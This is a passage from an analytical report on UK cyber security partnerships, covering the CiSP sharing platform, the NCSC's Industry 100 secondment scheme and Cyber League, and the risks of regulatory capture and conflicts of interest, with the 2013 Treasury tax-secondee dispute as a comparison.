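The platform held 29,000 pieces of content by 2021, which is the closest figure to a count of posts. That is about ten a day over eight years, or fewer than three in total for each of the 11,000 active members. The true average per member was probably lower, because government analysts and members who had since left wrote some of the content. Low averages are normal on large online forums, where a few people write most of the posts, and ten useful warnings a day would be plenty. But the total doesn't show how many of the items were warnings, how quickly they arrived or whether anybody used them.

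In 2014, the National Audit Office reported that both government and industry thought many more members could be actively involved. It also found that many companies feared damage to their reputations and were reluctant to share information about breaches unless regulators or the law forced them to. It cited a survey in which 67% of information security professionals thought that government and industry did not share intelligence effectively. The survey shows that opening CiSP had not quickly changed professional opinion, but it dates from the platform's second year and concerned sharing in general, so it is a poor guide to how CiSP later performed.

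### What users think they gain

Zibak, Sauerwein and Simpson, of the universities of Oxford and Innsbruck, ran the best recent survey of users. Between September and November 2020, they questioned 152 security professionals who used platforms for managing threat intelligence. They sent invitations mainly to people in the UK and Europe, through forums, mailing lists and personal contacts. Half of the respondents worked in information and communications and a quarter in finance.

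The typical user thought that the platform helped somewhat. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral. Average ratings for five statements about benefits, such as better detection of breaches and support in responding to incidents, ranged from 4.7 to 5.2, with improved awareness of the overall situation rated highest. Average ratings for satisfaction with the platform were lower, between 4.3 and 4.6, and individual ratings varied widely.

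Even this mild approval may be overstated. The researchers took their statements from an earlier survey of perceived benefits and barriers, reported in *Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Zibak and Simpson, 2019). They kept only the benefits that more than half of the earlier participants had agreed with, once neutral answers were excluded. People who had tried a platform and given up were also unlikely to answer a questionnaire for users. However, more than a third of respondents had under two years' experience in threat intelligence, so some may not yet have seen the benefits.

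The survey is more informative about what makes a platform useful. Ratings of a platform's benefits correlated at 0.65 with ratings of its content quality and at 0.54 with how much respondents used it, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match. The difference is modest, and people who like a platform tend to rate everything about it highly, but the result supports the view that better posts matter at least as much as more activity. The American experience is similar. CISA's *Enabling Threat-Informed Cybersecurity* says that the agency's automated system for sharing indicators initially prioritised speed, but that a decade later defenders still needed speed and valued context and precision over volume.

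Defenders' behaviour also suggests that sharing helps. techUK described people leaving CiSP for Slack channels and MISP, and they probably would not have bothered to move if they thought sharing was useless.

### Whether sharing prevents attacks

None of these surveys measured attacks. Showing that a post prevented one would require evidence that a member read it and blocked the address it listed, that the attacker later used that address, and that the attack would otherwise have succeeded. Most companies never learn whether it would have succeeded. A company might also have received the same address from a commercial supplier an hour later, in which case CiSP made little difference.

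In 2014 the National Audit Office found that the Cabinet Office was managing the £860 million government-wide cyber security programme effectively but could not yet show a clear link between its many outputs and the benefits. The audit office accepted that measuring how safe the country is in cyberspace is inherently difficult.

Five years later, the National Audit Office's *Progress of the 2016–2021 National Cyber Security Programme* (2019) examined the £1.3 billion successor programme. The Cabinet Office had chosen 326 performance measures but was not yet using 107 of them, either because it had little confidence in the evidence or because it planned to use them later. It had introduced a performance framework only in 2018 and could not tell which activities had the most effect. An exercise to learn lessons from the first programme, which covered CiSP's early years, had added little.

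The auditors made an exception for Active Cyber Defence, the NCSC's set of largely automatic protections. One tool had led to 54.5 million fake emails being blocked in 2017–18, and the UK's share of the world's phishing attacks had fallen from 5.3% to 2.2% in two years. The NCSC was still working out how these results compared with the size of the problem, and the same difficulty applies to the billion attempts blocked by Share and Defend. The NCSC can count what its own tools block, but when it helps one company warn another, any record of the result is held only by the second company.

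This difference can affect funding decisions. The government increased funding for Active Cyber Defence because of its success. A sharing platform might prevent as much harm per pound and still not get a similar increase, because the only evidence of its value is membership figures and users' opinions. No published document shows that this happened to CiSP.

Ciaran Martin relayed a blunter assessment of information sharing to Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy on 18 January 2021, less than five months after leaving the NCSC. According to the transcript, *One-off session with former chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre* (2021), he said that policies of encouraging companies to share and collaborate "had not really worked". He was recounting what Art Coviello, a former head of the American security company RSA, had told him about four strategies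 under Presidents George W. Bush and Obama. The remark is second-hand and concerns US efforts to encourage sharing, whereas CiSP also gave companies a platform and analysts.

Martin called the American approach passive and credited the UK's progress to a more active one, in which the NCSC took charge of incidents and tried to fix weaknesses in the internet that companies had no commercial reason to fix. The National Audit Office had similarly reported in 2019 that the government believed that its first programme had brought substantial improvements but that relying on market forces had not changed companies' behaviour fast enough. Both accounts support doing more than encouraging information sharing, but they don't show that sharing is useless. When the NCSC takes charge of an incident, it still needs companies to tell it what they have seen.

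At the same hearing, Toby Harris, a Labour peer, complained that the NCSC's annual review described many activities but few outcomes. "That is a fair cop," Martin replied. He said the NCSC's takedown work had cut the average time a malicious website stayed up from more than a day to 45 minutes, but much of the harm happens in the first hour, so harm had fallen by a smaller proportion than time online. Martin suggested that several governments could jointly fund objective research into better measures.

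A sharing platform could do a modest version of that research. When a bank posts a malicious address, the operator could ask members a week later whether they had searched their logs for it and whether they had found it. If 400 had searched and three had found the address, the post would have helped to expose three possible intrusions, which is much better evidence that sharing helps than a count of readers. But answering is also a contribution that takes time and may mean admitting to an intrusion, so the members with the most to report would be the least willing to reply.

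CiSP's own records could be used to answer some of the easier questions. Murdoch wrote in 2023 that the records would show whether the changes of ownership had promoted sharing and whether information had become more timely and relevant, but he gave no figures. They should at least show how many members ever posted and whether posts became less frequent as more strangers joined.

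## Bringing company staff into the agency

GCHQ already had thousands of company staff working inside it when the NCSC set up Industry 100 (i100). In a speech in March 2017, a month after the NCSC's offices opened, Ciaran Martin compared GCHQ's 3,000 private-sector consultants with its 6,000 civil servants, according to Dallaway's interview with two of the centre's directors, *Alex Dewdney & Chris Ensor, NCSC, GCHQ*. GCHQ pays for its consultants' work, but an i100 secondee stays on their employer's payroll, spends most of the week on their ordinary job, and is useful to the NCSC largely because of that job.

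Alex Dewdney, then the director of engagement, said companies lent effort to work on shared problems and their staff gained experience in return. Chris Ensor, the deputy director for cyber skills and growth, called GCHQ, which has a ring-shaped headquarters in Cheltenham, "a donut with razor-wiring around it". He said the wire sometimes stopped GCHQ's own staff from working with others, an obstacle that any such scheme has to overcome.

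### From the form to the first day

Applicants to i100 send the NCSC an expression-of-interest form and a CV. Their employer has to agree, because it will keep paying their salary. In the scheme's first year the NCSC also listed particular vacancies. UKAuthority's *National Cyber Security Centre says it still has roles to fill* reports that in late August 2017 these included roles investigating the security of internet-connected devices, securing web applications, and working on the "virtualisation" of telecoms platforms, which means running a phone network's functions as software on ordinary servers.

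A listed vacancy shows a company what work its employee would do at the NCSC. An open application form can bring in skills that no NCSC team had thought to request, but applicants may know little about what they would be doing, which makes it harder to persuade their managers to release them.

The NCSC then looks for a team that could use the applicant's skills. For example, a power company engineer who knows a great deal about substation control equipment would probably be more useful to a team writing advice for energy companies than to one analysing criminals' software. If the NCSC finds a match, the applicant and the team have an informal chat in which both can ask questions. This takes about an hour and can reveal a poor fit before vetting starts.

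A team that chooses a secondee through an informal chat may pick somebody agreeable. Philip Hammond said at the launch that secondees were there to test and challenge the government's thinking. A team that has spent six months on a piece of guidance needs an engineer who will explain that no power company could follow it, but may not warm to one who says so in the chat.

Every secondee must then pass the Security Check, the vetting level for regular access to SECRET material. According to the Home Office's *How long will it take to process my security clearance application?*, 75% of clearances for its own applicants come through within 38 calendar days. The time for i100 secondees may differ, but 38 days is a long wait for someone who will come in for 12 days a year. The Home Office can sometimes transfer a clearance from an earlier job, and if the NCSC can do the same, some secondees could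 start sooner.

Vetting takes time, but it allows secondees to take part in discussions of intelligence. The NCSC could have required Developed Vetting, the higher level, but this can take over six months according to the Institute for Government, which would put off most employers. Dewdney told Dallaway that nobody needed it to work in the NCSC's London building, and that much of the centre's work did not require it. But in 2017 most of the NCSC's 600 to 700 staff were in Cheltenham and just over 100 were in London or about to move there, so a secondee in the London office would have been far from most of their new colleagues.

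The government's *SC guidance pack for applicants* explains that a security clearance may come with restrictions, including some to manage a possible conflict of interest. Officials could in principle clear the power company's engineer for most of a team's work but keep them off, for example, a project that involves a rival.

A secondee would normally sign a non-disclosure agreement before starting, although the NCSC's outline of the process does not list one. Vetting mainly assesses whether somebody can be trusted with the state's secrets, and an agreement can also cover other companies' secrets. The engineer may learn, for instance, that another power company has left a remote-access system open to the internet. An agreement makes it safer for the NCSC to discuss such things in front of the engineer. But the employer, which is paying for the engineer's time, cannot ask about what the agreement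 covers, so it benefits less from the secondment when the agreement is broader.

### Which companies can spare somebody

Secondees work for the NCSC for between one day a week and one day a month, and their employer pays them throughout. The NCSC says this is to preserve independence, but whether it does depends on what else the employer stands to gain. Employers also keep paying secondees under Civil Service Careers' *DDaT digital secondment programme*, which brings digital specialists into other parts of government, but the government offers to reimburse those employers.

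Without reimbursement, the scheme is much easier for a large company to join. If a bank has 400 security staff, lending one of them for a day a week takes up 0.05% of the team's working time. A company with a security team of four would lose 5%, and would have only three people to respond if an intrusion happened on a day when the fourth was away. Lending someone for one day a month would take up only about 1% of the small team's time, which is probably the main argument for allowing such a small commitment.

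The rewards also suit large companies better. ITPro's *Inside the NCSC's plan to create a national threat tracking A-Team* lists what employers get: a chance to challenge and help shape the government's thinking, contacts across government and the security industry, and a better understanding of how a government department works. All of these are useful to a company that sells to the government or answers to several regulators, but they are of little use to a furniture manufacturer, even one with worse security.

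ITPro also gives the best available figures on how widely placements are spread. In early 2024 the scheme had 127 placements from 87 organisations, an average of about one and a half each. At least 47 organisations must have had exactly one, because if more than 40 had two or more, the total would have passed 127. So a few very large companies had not taken over the scheme, though all 87 organisations could still have been large. The figures don't show how many small companies applied or considered applying.

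### A day a week or a day a month

Part-time secondees still work at their companies, so their knowledge is only a few days old. A power company's engineer might deal with problems caused by a software update on Wednesday and explain them on Thursday to the officials who recommended it. An engineer who left for a two-year posting would know the company's systems well at first but would gradually fall behind, which would hurt both the NCSC and the employer.

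Secondees who come in once a month cannot get as deeply involved in the work. They miss about 20 working days between visits, in which an incident can begin and end. Even on slower work, they will spend part of each visit finding out what has changed. If that takes three hours of a seven-and-a-half-hour day, it uses 40% of their time. One day a month is enough to review a draft, answer a technical question or warn a team that its plan will not work, but not to run an investigation, and colleagues will probably not think of ringing the secondee when something odd turns up.

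Long placements make up for some of this. The NCSC reported in October 2025 that it had 160 secondees, 43 of whom had joined that year. At least 117 had therefore been there since the year before. Because 160 was a record, fewer than 43 people can have left during the year. Most secondees therefore seem to stay more than a year, which gives someone who visits monthly time to learn how a team works and to see whether anybody acted on their advice.

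### What secondees have worked on

The 2017 vacancies were in specialised technical areas, and the NCSC still seems to find secondees most useful there. The NCSC says that i100 has since added expertise in artificial intelligence, biometric authentication and post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand attack by future quantum computers). To hire specialists in these fields, an agency would have to compete with companies that pay far more, and it may need each specialist only occasionally.

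The secondees' contribution to Share and Defend, the NCSC's site-blocking service, shows more clearly what an outsider can add. They worked mainly on threat intelligence data and the sharing of indicators. GCHQ knows which sites it wants blocked, but someone who works with such data at a company is more likely to know what format a provider's equipment accepts, how quickly it can load a new list, and what happens when an entry is wrong. It is much easier to get these details right early than to discover them after the launch.

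Secondees also helped the NCSC to work with more than 15 countries, including Ukraine and South Korea, through workshops on the British approach to public-private partnership. Kat Sommer of the security company NCC Group told MPs that foreign delegations came to the UK to learn about i100 in particular, and that the scheme had made companies "partners not just providers" (NCC Group, 2025). NCC Group has been a partner from the start, so it has good reason to speak well of the scheme, and foreign interest is better evidence of the scheme's reputation than of its results.

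Some secondees are senior. A post on the NCSC's website, *Inside Industry 100*, is subtitled "the on-loan CTO", which implies that the scheme has borrowed at least one chief technology officer. Besides correcting an official document, as a junior engineer could, a chief technology officer can question whether the team should be writing it, and has the authority to change what their own company does. Their seniority also makes them harder for the employer to spare, but an employer that wants to influence policy would rather send them than a junior engineer.

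In Civil Service World's *On the outside you think government is slow*, Andrew Rogoyski described an earlier move from industry into Whitehall, though it is not identified as an i100 placement. He recalled that officials looked at everything from the UK's point of view and so assumed they could influence technology companies. He had to explain "quite brutally" that these companies operate globally and must balance the interests of many governments. He said his colleagues took it well and used what he told them.

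That conversation is hard to imagine on a platform like CiSP. The officials did not know they were missing anything, so they would not have asked, and no company would have posted a message telling the government that it was less important than it thought. Knowledge also passed from government to industry. Rogoyski applied what he had learned to running the cyber group at techUK, the technology trade association, so it could reach many companies instead of only his own employer, whereas an i100 secondee who returns to a single bank has a smaller audience.

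### How much labour this amounts to

If all 160 secondees worked one day a week, they would equal 32 full-time staff working five days a week. If they all worked one day a month, they would equal 7.4 full-time staff, since a month has about 21.7 working days. The NCSC does not publish how often secondees work. If half worked weekly and half monthly, they would equal about 20 full-time staff.

The scheme would add between 1% and 5% to the NCSC's 2017 staff of 600 to 700. The share is probably lower now, because the centre was planning to grow. The number of secondees is also tiny compared with GCHQ's 3,000 consultants.

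If an experienced security specialist costs an employer £100,000 a year in salary, pension and taxes, companies give the NCSC work worth between about £740,000 and £3.2 million a year. Even the higher figure is little more than 1% of the £285 million that the centre's budget was due to reach by 2021. The NCSC could afford to pay for the secondees' time, so free labour cannot be the main reason for the scheme.

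A headcount also doesn't show how the scheme differs from hiring. Thirty-two new employees would know their former workplaces, but that knowledge would go out of date. The 160 secondees have current jobs in perhaps 100 organisations, if the ratio of people to organisations has stayed near its 2024 level. When the agency needs to know whether advice would work in a water company, one day with somebody who works at one is more useful than five days with a generalist.

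The i100 scheme grew from 127 placements in early 2024 to 160 in October 2025, a rise of 26%. By October 2025, energy had overtaken finance as the largest source of secondees among critical national infrastructure sectors. The October 2025 figures were still the latest on the NCSC's i100 page in April 2026.

### What the hosts think

The NCSC asked the teams that host secondees how much the secondees contributed to its work. The hosts rated over 80% of them "valuable", "highly valuable" or "indispensable", and the impact was highest in the part of the NCSC concerned with national resilience. If the hosts rated every secondee, at least 128 received one of those three ratings and up to 32 received a lower one.

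This is better evidence than anything published about posts on CiSP, because it at least comes from people who saw the work. So many teams are unlikely to have been completely wrong about whether a colleague was useful. The figure also isn't so high that it suggests hosts automatically praised everyone.

But the NCSC combined the top three ratings, so outsiders can't tell whether most secondees were indispensable or merely valuable. The hosts also had reasons to be generous, since they had usually met the secondees before agreeing to take them and were not paying for them. A manager who gets free help for a day a month may call it valuable if it saves the team an afternoon. The same manager might have answered differently if asked to choose between the secondee and a fifth of a permanent employee's time.

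A host also cannot easily see whether a secondee's advice was right. Suppose the power company's engineer persuades a team to drop a recommendation because it would be too expensive for operators. The team may be grateful for the warning and rate the engineer highly. It would give the same rating if the recommendation was affordable and the engineer's employer simply did not want to pay for it. Hosts' ratings therefore do not measure capture, in which a public body comes to serve the companies it deals with, and subtle capture might even raise the ratings.

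The ratings also leave out the employers, whose view decides whether the scheme continues, and the companies that the NCSC's advice is meant to help. In 2017 the NCSC was collecting feedback from the first participants and planned to publish it soon. It would be more useful now to ask each host to name one decision that changed because of the secondee, and to have someone outside the team check whether the change was good. For a contribution to Share and Defend, the check might simply involve asking the internet providers whether the data now arrives in a form they can use.

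### Analysts who sit together

In the Fusion Cell, government and industry analysts worked side by side on what CiSP members posted. Because attacks could happen at any time, a secondee who came in once a month would have been of little use. A company would have had to lend an analyst for much more of the week, at a correspondingly higher cost.

The advantage of sitting together is clearest when a warning needs more than one kind of knowledge. Suppose a bank posts a malicious address. A government analyst checks secret sources and finds that a criminal group has used it before. An analyst on loan from a telecoms company recognises it as a shared server that also hosts several thousand small shops. Telling all Fusion Cell members to block the address would harm the shops, so the two analysts agree to recommend that members search their logs for it but block only the malicious domain name.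 This might take ten minutes across a desk but could take all day by email, if the government analyst thought to ask at all.

Government and industry staff were exchanging judgement as well as data. Government staff could bring knowledge of the attackers, and industry staff knew how a warning would affect a real network. Having someone from industry sit next to live reports brings faster answers, but it is hard to do this without also showing them more of other companies' problems, including who wrote anonymous posts.

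Finance has its own joint body, the industry-led Financial Sector Cyber Collaboration Centre. It brings banks and other financial companies together with the NCSC, the National Crime Agency and the financial authorities to identify threats to the whole sector and coordinate the response. Officials join the companies' discussion, and the companies have more say over its subject than they do under i100, where their staff join an official team and work on what the NCSC needs. The companies can share details of attacks on their own systems, and the NCSC can add what it is free to disclose about the attackers.

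How well this works will depend on how often the same people meet. Bank analysts who share a room learn whose judgement to trust and can ask questions they would be embarrassed to put in writing. If they only join a weekly call, they will tend to report what they have already cleared with their managers. People may also be less frank in front of officials from the financial authorities, some of which regulate the banks. CiSP's later rules kept such officials out.

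A sector team will quickly understand an attack on a payment system, but it can miss threats in other industries, as CiSP's Secret Groups can, so it relies on the NCSC to pass warnings to and from those industries.

### Cyber League, for people with less time

Cyber League takes much less time than i100 because its members attend separate events instead of joining a team. Organisations register by filling in a form, but this does not guarantee an invitation. When the NCSC plans an event, it reviews the forms and invites organisations with suitable expertise and access to information.

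| | Industry 100 | Cyber League |
|---|---|---|
| Time | One day a week to one day a month | Separate events, by invitation |
| Work | A placement in an NCSC team | Workshops and discussions of threats |
| Who may take part | Staff whose skills match a team's needs | Prominent organisations in cyber security and threat intelligence; at launch, up to three people from each |
| Checks | Security Check | At launch, security checks and five consecutive years' UK residence |

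The lighter arrangement is good for questions that need several opinions at once. If the NCSC wants to know whether a criminal group has changed its methods, it can bring together analysts from six security companies for an afternoon. Each company sees different victims, so together they may see a pattern that none could see alone. Raj Samani of the security company Rapid7 told ITPro that the industry tended to get too bogged down in speculation about threats and vulnerabilities. A few hours with NCSC analysts, who can sometimes indicate which theories deserve attention, might help.

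An afternoon at the Cyber League is too short to provide much of what i100 offers. Members do not watch officials draft advice, so they are unlikely to notice a mistaken assumption like the one Rogoyski found. They also learn less about other companies, which makes them less of a risk. Because the NCSC chooses the topic and the guests, the League is better at answering the NCSC's questions than at pointing out when they are the wrong questions.

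The League is also narrower than i100 in that its members must provide cyber security services or products. On the published criteria, this would exclude an ordinary power company, although energy now supplies more i100 secondees than any other infrastructure sector. An engineer there who cannot spare a day a month has no lighter version of i100 to join. ITPro expected most League members to come through i100. If they did, Cyber League has mainly given existing secondees another way to contribute, and has done less to reach companies that could not spare any staff.

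## Keeping lent staff and their employers from steering the agency

A company that lends its staff to the government presumably expects something in return. Andrew Rogoyski told Civil Service World that his employer sent him to the Cabinet Office because it needed to better understand how government worked and wanted to contribute. Both aims are legitimate, but a company that wanted to influence official decisions in its favour would lend staff in the same way.

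Economists and political scientists call the danger capture. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that regulation usually ends up serving the regulated industry, because a few companies with a lot at stake try harder to influence it than millions of customers who each lose a little. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They count regulation as captured only if it repeatedly serves the industry at the public's expense and the industry has worked to bring this about. They call capture strong if the public would be better off without the regulation, and weak if the public still benefits but less than it should.

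These writers were writing about regulators, but the NCSC can't fine a company or keep it out of a market. Its advice would have to become very bad before the public was better off without it, so weak capture is more likely. For example, the advice might become a little more expensive to follow than it needs to be, or favour large suppliers slightly.

### Guidance that suits the employer

Suppose an NCSC team is writing advice on how hospital staff should log in to their computers, and one of its secondees works for a company that sells fingerprint readers. Without mentioning the product, the secondee could suggest a technical requirement that their employer's readers meet and cheaper ones don't, and the officials reading the draft would see it as an expert's judgement. The secondee may even sincerely think the requirement is necessary, since people tend to think well of a technology they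 have worked on for years.

Such a requirement could be worth a lot of money. The University of Bristol and Imperial College London's *A UK cyber growth action plan* (2025) draws on interviews and roundtables with 93 people, who saw association with the NCSC's name as one of the most valuable aids to commercial success. The plan recommends that the NCSC help the industry grow, partly by "guiding and validating cyber businesses", without neglecting its existing work. If the NCSC started validating companies while their employees worked in its teams, its conflicts of interest would become much more serious.

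The safeguard that the NCSC mentions most prominently is that employers keep paying their secondees, which according to its *Industry 100* page is "to maintain independence". This makes secondees more independent of the NCSC, because they can criticise a draft without risking their salary, whereas a paid consultant's firm may be hoping for another contract. But secondees still depend on their employer for promotion and bonuses, and the employer may have a commercial interest in the NCSC's advice, for example if it sells fingerprint readers.

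The arrangement can also leave discipline to the employer. In a secondment agreement used by the ICO, the employer pays the secondee and deals with any misconduct the ICO reports under its own procedures. If the NCSC's agreements are similar, a company could have to judge an employee for conduct that had benefited the company.

The civil service has more detailed rules on conflicts of interest. The UK Government's *Declaration and management of outside interests* adopts the National Audit Office's definition, under which a conflict exists if a secondary interest could influence somebody's judgement, whether or not they benefit. People must declare relevant interests before starting a role, including a secondment into government. A manager then decides whether any conflict is actual, potential or only perceived. Potential and perceived conflicts may continue under precautions such as closer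 monitoring, but an actual conflict must be removed, for example by changing the person's duties.

These rules are hard to apply to i100. They treat an outside job as a likely conflict if it uses the same knowledge and skills as the official one, and i100 chooses people because of that overlap. The NCSC would have to take the fingerprint company's employee off the login advice, the work the employee knows most about, unless it read the rules so loosely that they offered little protection.

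Under *Managing conflicts of interest of EPSRC-seconded staff*, the research funder UK Research and Innovation keeps executive secondees to its engineering and physical sciences council out of funding decisions in their own field, but lets them check that the wording of a funding call is clear. Similarly, the NCSC could ask the fingerprint expert whether a hospital could follow the advice, and leave an official to decide what to recommend.

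The civil service rules may not bind the NCSC, because they rest on the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, whose chapter on the civil service excludes GCHQ. GCHQ may have equivalent rules, but the i100 page covers only vetting, not declarations of interests. Government Digital and Data's *Digital Secondments Programme Brochure* (2026), for a scheme elsewhere in government, asks applicants to declare outside interests along with their CV. The NCSC could publish the same requirement without revealing secrets.

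Version 5.0 of CiSP's published terms barred members from using the platform to sell or recruit. Without that rule, a company that posted about an intrusion might have received a dozen sales pitches in reply and probably would not have posted again. But the ban worked only against behaviour that everybody could recognise, and nobody would recognise a slanted technical requirement as a sales pitch.

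Secondees from rival companies are more likely to notice the slant. If the team also included somebody from a company that sells a different login system, that person would have the knowledge and the motive to object. The NCSC can probably arrange this fairly often, since its secondees come from many organisations. However, rivals won't object to advice that suits all of them, such as a recommendation that everybody buy more security products. The team needs somebody from a company that buys these products to challenge that kind of advice, which is a good reason to welcome the growing number of secondees from energy companies.

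### What the employer learns

A secondee can also benefit their employer through what they learn, even if they don't influence the agency's decisions. The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, which cover jobs that officials take after leaving government, identify knowledge of unannounced policy and sensitive information about competitors as things that could give a new employer an improper advantage. A secondee from a security company might hear that the NCSC is about to advise hospitals to replace a certain kind of equipment, or that a rival's product has a serious flaw.

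The surest protection is to keep such information from the secondee, as CiSP did by excluding company secondees from Secret Groups unless they were invited. But the more an agency relies on this, the less use it gets from its secondees.

Non-disclosure terms allow secondees to see more, but they are better at preventing secondees from disclosing information than from using it. Suppose a secondee learns that hospitals will soon need to replace some equipment, and the next day their employer asks which product to develop. The secondee could recommend the replacement without revealing the secret, perhaps without even noticing that it had influenced the advice.

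This problem is worse for part-time secondees than for people who spend a year in government, because much of what a full-time secondee learns will be public or out of date by the time they go back. An employer could help by keeping its secondee away from bids for government work and decisions about products in the same field. It is more likely to do so if it has signed a promise, so an agreement between the agency, the secondee and the employer is better than one with the secondee alone.

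### Tax advisers at the Treasury

The Treasury uses such three-way agreements, and a dispute in 2013 exposed gaps in them. The four largest accountancy firms, Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC, had been lending staff to the Treasury to give technical advice on new tax laws. The firms also earned £2 billion a year from tax work in the UK.

At a hearing in January 2013, Margaret Hodge, who chaired the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, told KPMG that one of its employees had been the lead policy adviser on the "patent box" while on secondment to the Treasury, according to Tax Journal's *Treasury and HMRC ask tax professionals to provide technical support*. The patent box is a lower rate of tax on income from patents. The employee had since joined a KPMG team that advised clients on it.

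The committee's April report also criticised KPMG's marketing. Macclesfield Express' *Accountants helping rich avoid tax* describes brochures in which KPMG highlighted its staff's role in developing the rules. One, "Patent Box: what's in it for you", presented the law as an opportunity to pay less tax and offered help with the "preparation of defendable expense allocation". In UK Parliament's *HMRC weak in efforts dealing with tax avoidance* (2013), Hodge called the arrangement "a ridiculous conflict of interest" and wanted a code of conduct for tax advisers to ban it.

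The firms replied that their staff gave advice when asked and did not make policy. Jane McCormick, KPMG's head of tax, told the hearing that the patent box was bringing new business to the UK, as Parliament had intended, and that KPMG helped clients use it for that purpose. In Tax Journal's *PAC's analysis 'bears almost no resemblance to reality'*, Bill Dodwell of Deloitte said that its secondees had always reported to experienced officials and had "never driven any policy initiative". Jim Harra of HMRC said that there were very few secondees and that senior officials directed them closely. He conceded that they "do go back out with some expertise", but said HMRC watched what the firms then advised. A Treasury spokesperson called it "totally absurd" to suggest that government shouldn't work with the people its policies affect.

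Hodge in effect accused the firms of shaping the law and of selling what they had learned from helping with it. The evidence for the first accusation is weak, because the committee did not trace any flaw in the patent box to the secondee. The firms said they gave only technical advice, but such advice could still shape the law. As the committee pointed out, few MPs are tax experts, so Parliament relies on it. An NCSC manager who can't judge a technical requirement relies on advice in a similar way.

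The evidence for the second accusation is much stronger, because KPMG itself had advertised the connection. It had gained a commercial advantage from a public role, and smaller accountancy firms that had lent nobody to the Treasury could not advertise the same experience. The advertising doesn't show that KPMG helped anybody to abuse the law. The patent box was meant to reduce companies' tax bills, and a company could reasonably pay for help in claiming it.

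The UK Government formally rejected the proposed code. It agreed that adequate safeguards were needed but said they already existed. Secondees signed an agreement with the Treasury and their employer, promising to keep official information confidential. They had to report any potential conflict of interest immediately, and a breach could lead to disciplinary action or, in some circumstances, court action.

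This was a reasonable answer to a complaint about leaks, but Hodge was objecting to advisers benefiting from knowing why officials had drafted the law as they had. By the time a client could use the patent box, the law was public, so an adviser could use that knowledge without revealing a secret. A secondee could therefore keep every promise in the agreement and still do what the committee objected to.

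A House of Lords committee also objected to HMRC's use of staff from the four firms, according to UK Parliament's *Report on corporate taxation*. The Public Accounts Committee returned to the firms' role in tax avoidance and repeated its request for a code of conduct in UK Parliament's *Tax avoidance* (2015).

The nearest equivalent at the NCSC would be a security company that advertised its employees' part in writing official guidance and then charged customers for help in following it. This would do less harm than the same behaviour in tax, where helping companies use the law better may lose the Treasury money. Companies that follow NCSC guidance better usually become safer, which is what the NCSC wants.

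There is also a case for encouraging companies to promote the guidance. Kat Sommer of NCC Group told MPs that the NCSC was very well known among security specialists but much less so in the rest of society, and that private partners could act as "ambassadors and amplifiers". The NCSC could allow this and still forbid companies to mention their secondees in advertising. This rule would be easy to enforce because advertisements are public.

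### Skills the agency lacks

An agency can also lose its independence without any secondee behaving badly. In 2013 the four accountancy firms had about 250 specialists in transfer pricing (the prices that parts of a multinational company charge each other), while HMRC had 65. With so few, HMRC would have found it hard to check everything the firms said. In its reply to the committee, the government promised 15 more specialists, which would reduce the ratio from almost four to one to about three to one.

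Companies may also threaten to withdraw their help. When Hodge criticised the secondments, Mike Truman, editor of *Taxation* magazine, said that if the government didn't want tax advisers' unpaid work, the advisers would gladly do better-paid work instead. Truman was defending people who felt insulted, but an official who couldn't manage without them would have had to take the remark seriously. Because employers pay the salaries of i100 secondees, a company can withdraw one without losing a fee, which makes this dependence slightly worse.

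i100 supplies only a small part of the NCSC's labour, so the agency as a whole doesn't depend on it. But one of its teams could depend heavily on a single secondee in a narrow field, which is a problem if nobody on the permanent staff would notice when that person was wrong. Somebody would almost certainly notice a mistake about encryption, since GCHQ's mathematicians invented public-key encryption in secret before academics discovered it independently. That is less certain for biometric authentication or AI, two of the fields in which the NCSC says i100 has added expertise.

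The NCSC has to employ enough specialists of its own to check what secondees tell it, or at least get a second opinion from a university or another company, because declarations of interest and non-disclosure terms can't keep secondees and their employers from steering the agency.

### Shared views and future jobs

Officials may also come to see things as companies do, without anyone offering them anything. The law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture. He argues that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they see as part of their own group, look up to, or know socially. Carpenter and Moss's test might not count this as capture, because the companies may not have intended it.

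At the NCSC, secondees' influence on officials would be hard to separate from what officials learn from them. When Rogoyski corrected officials' mistaken idea of their influence over technology companies, he also taught them to see things from the companies' side. Most of what secondees say about the difficulties of running a network is probably true, but an official who hears about those difficulties every week, and seldom meets anyone harmed by a company's poor security, may come to give the difficulties too much weight.

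The Treasury had a similar problem with its working groups on tax. In a BBC documentary in January 2013, the minister David Gauke said that businesses had "absolutely not" captured the government. Asked who in the groups argued against lower tax rates, he replied that he met plenty of people with other views, but that the groups existed to hear from the businesses affected. The NCSC also hears other views outside i100. Within i100, those least likely to be represented are small companies that can't spare staff and members of the public whose data companies hold.

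Hope of a better-paid job could have a similar effect. An official who expects to apply to a large technology company in two years has a reason not to annoy it now. Senior people do move between the NCSC and industry. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, came from PwC. Ian Levy, a former technical director of the NCSC, appeared before MPs as Amazon's vice president of security in February 2026, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Neither move suggests impropriety, and Levy's knowledge may well make Amazon's customers safer, but junior staff can see from such moves that good jobs are available in industry.

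Secondees can also attract job offers. After about a year at the Cabinet Office, Rogoyski took a senior job at CGI, another technology supplier. The company that had lent him to learn how government worked lost much of the benefit to CGI. CiSP banned recruiting only on its platform, so its rule would not have prevented a move like this.

The Cabinet Office's rules on jobs after government allow a waiting period of up to two years before an official takes up a new post. The most senior officials also face a general two-year ban on lobbying government for their new employer. These rules can make the reward for favouring a company a little less attractive by delaying it, but they can't undo decisions the official made while in post. They suit secondees even less well, because a waiting period can't be applied to somebody who works at the NCSC one day and for their employer the next.

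Outsiders can now see more of how the rules work, though perhaps not at the NCSC. The Civil Service Commission took over advice on senior officials' applications in October 2025 and said it would publish that advice once an appointment was taken up or announced. In *Advising on exits*, its head, Gisela Stuart (2025), noted that departments handle the vast majority of cases themselves. According to Civil Service World's *Revolving-doors shakeup*, the Commission was therefore also to audit departments' decisions about less senior staff to make them more consistent. But the Cabinet Office tells former senior members of the intelligence agencies to consult their own department instead of the Commission. Because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, the public may never learn what conditions people leaving the NCSC have to meet.

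### Whether anybody has abused the scheme

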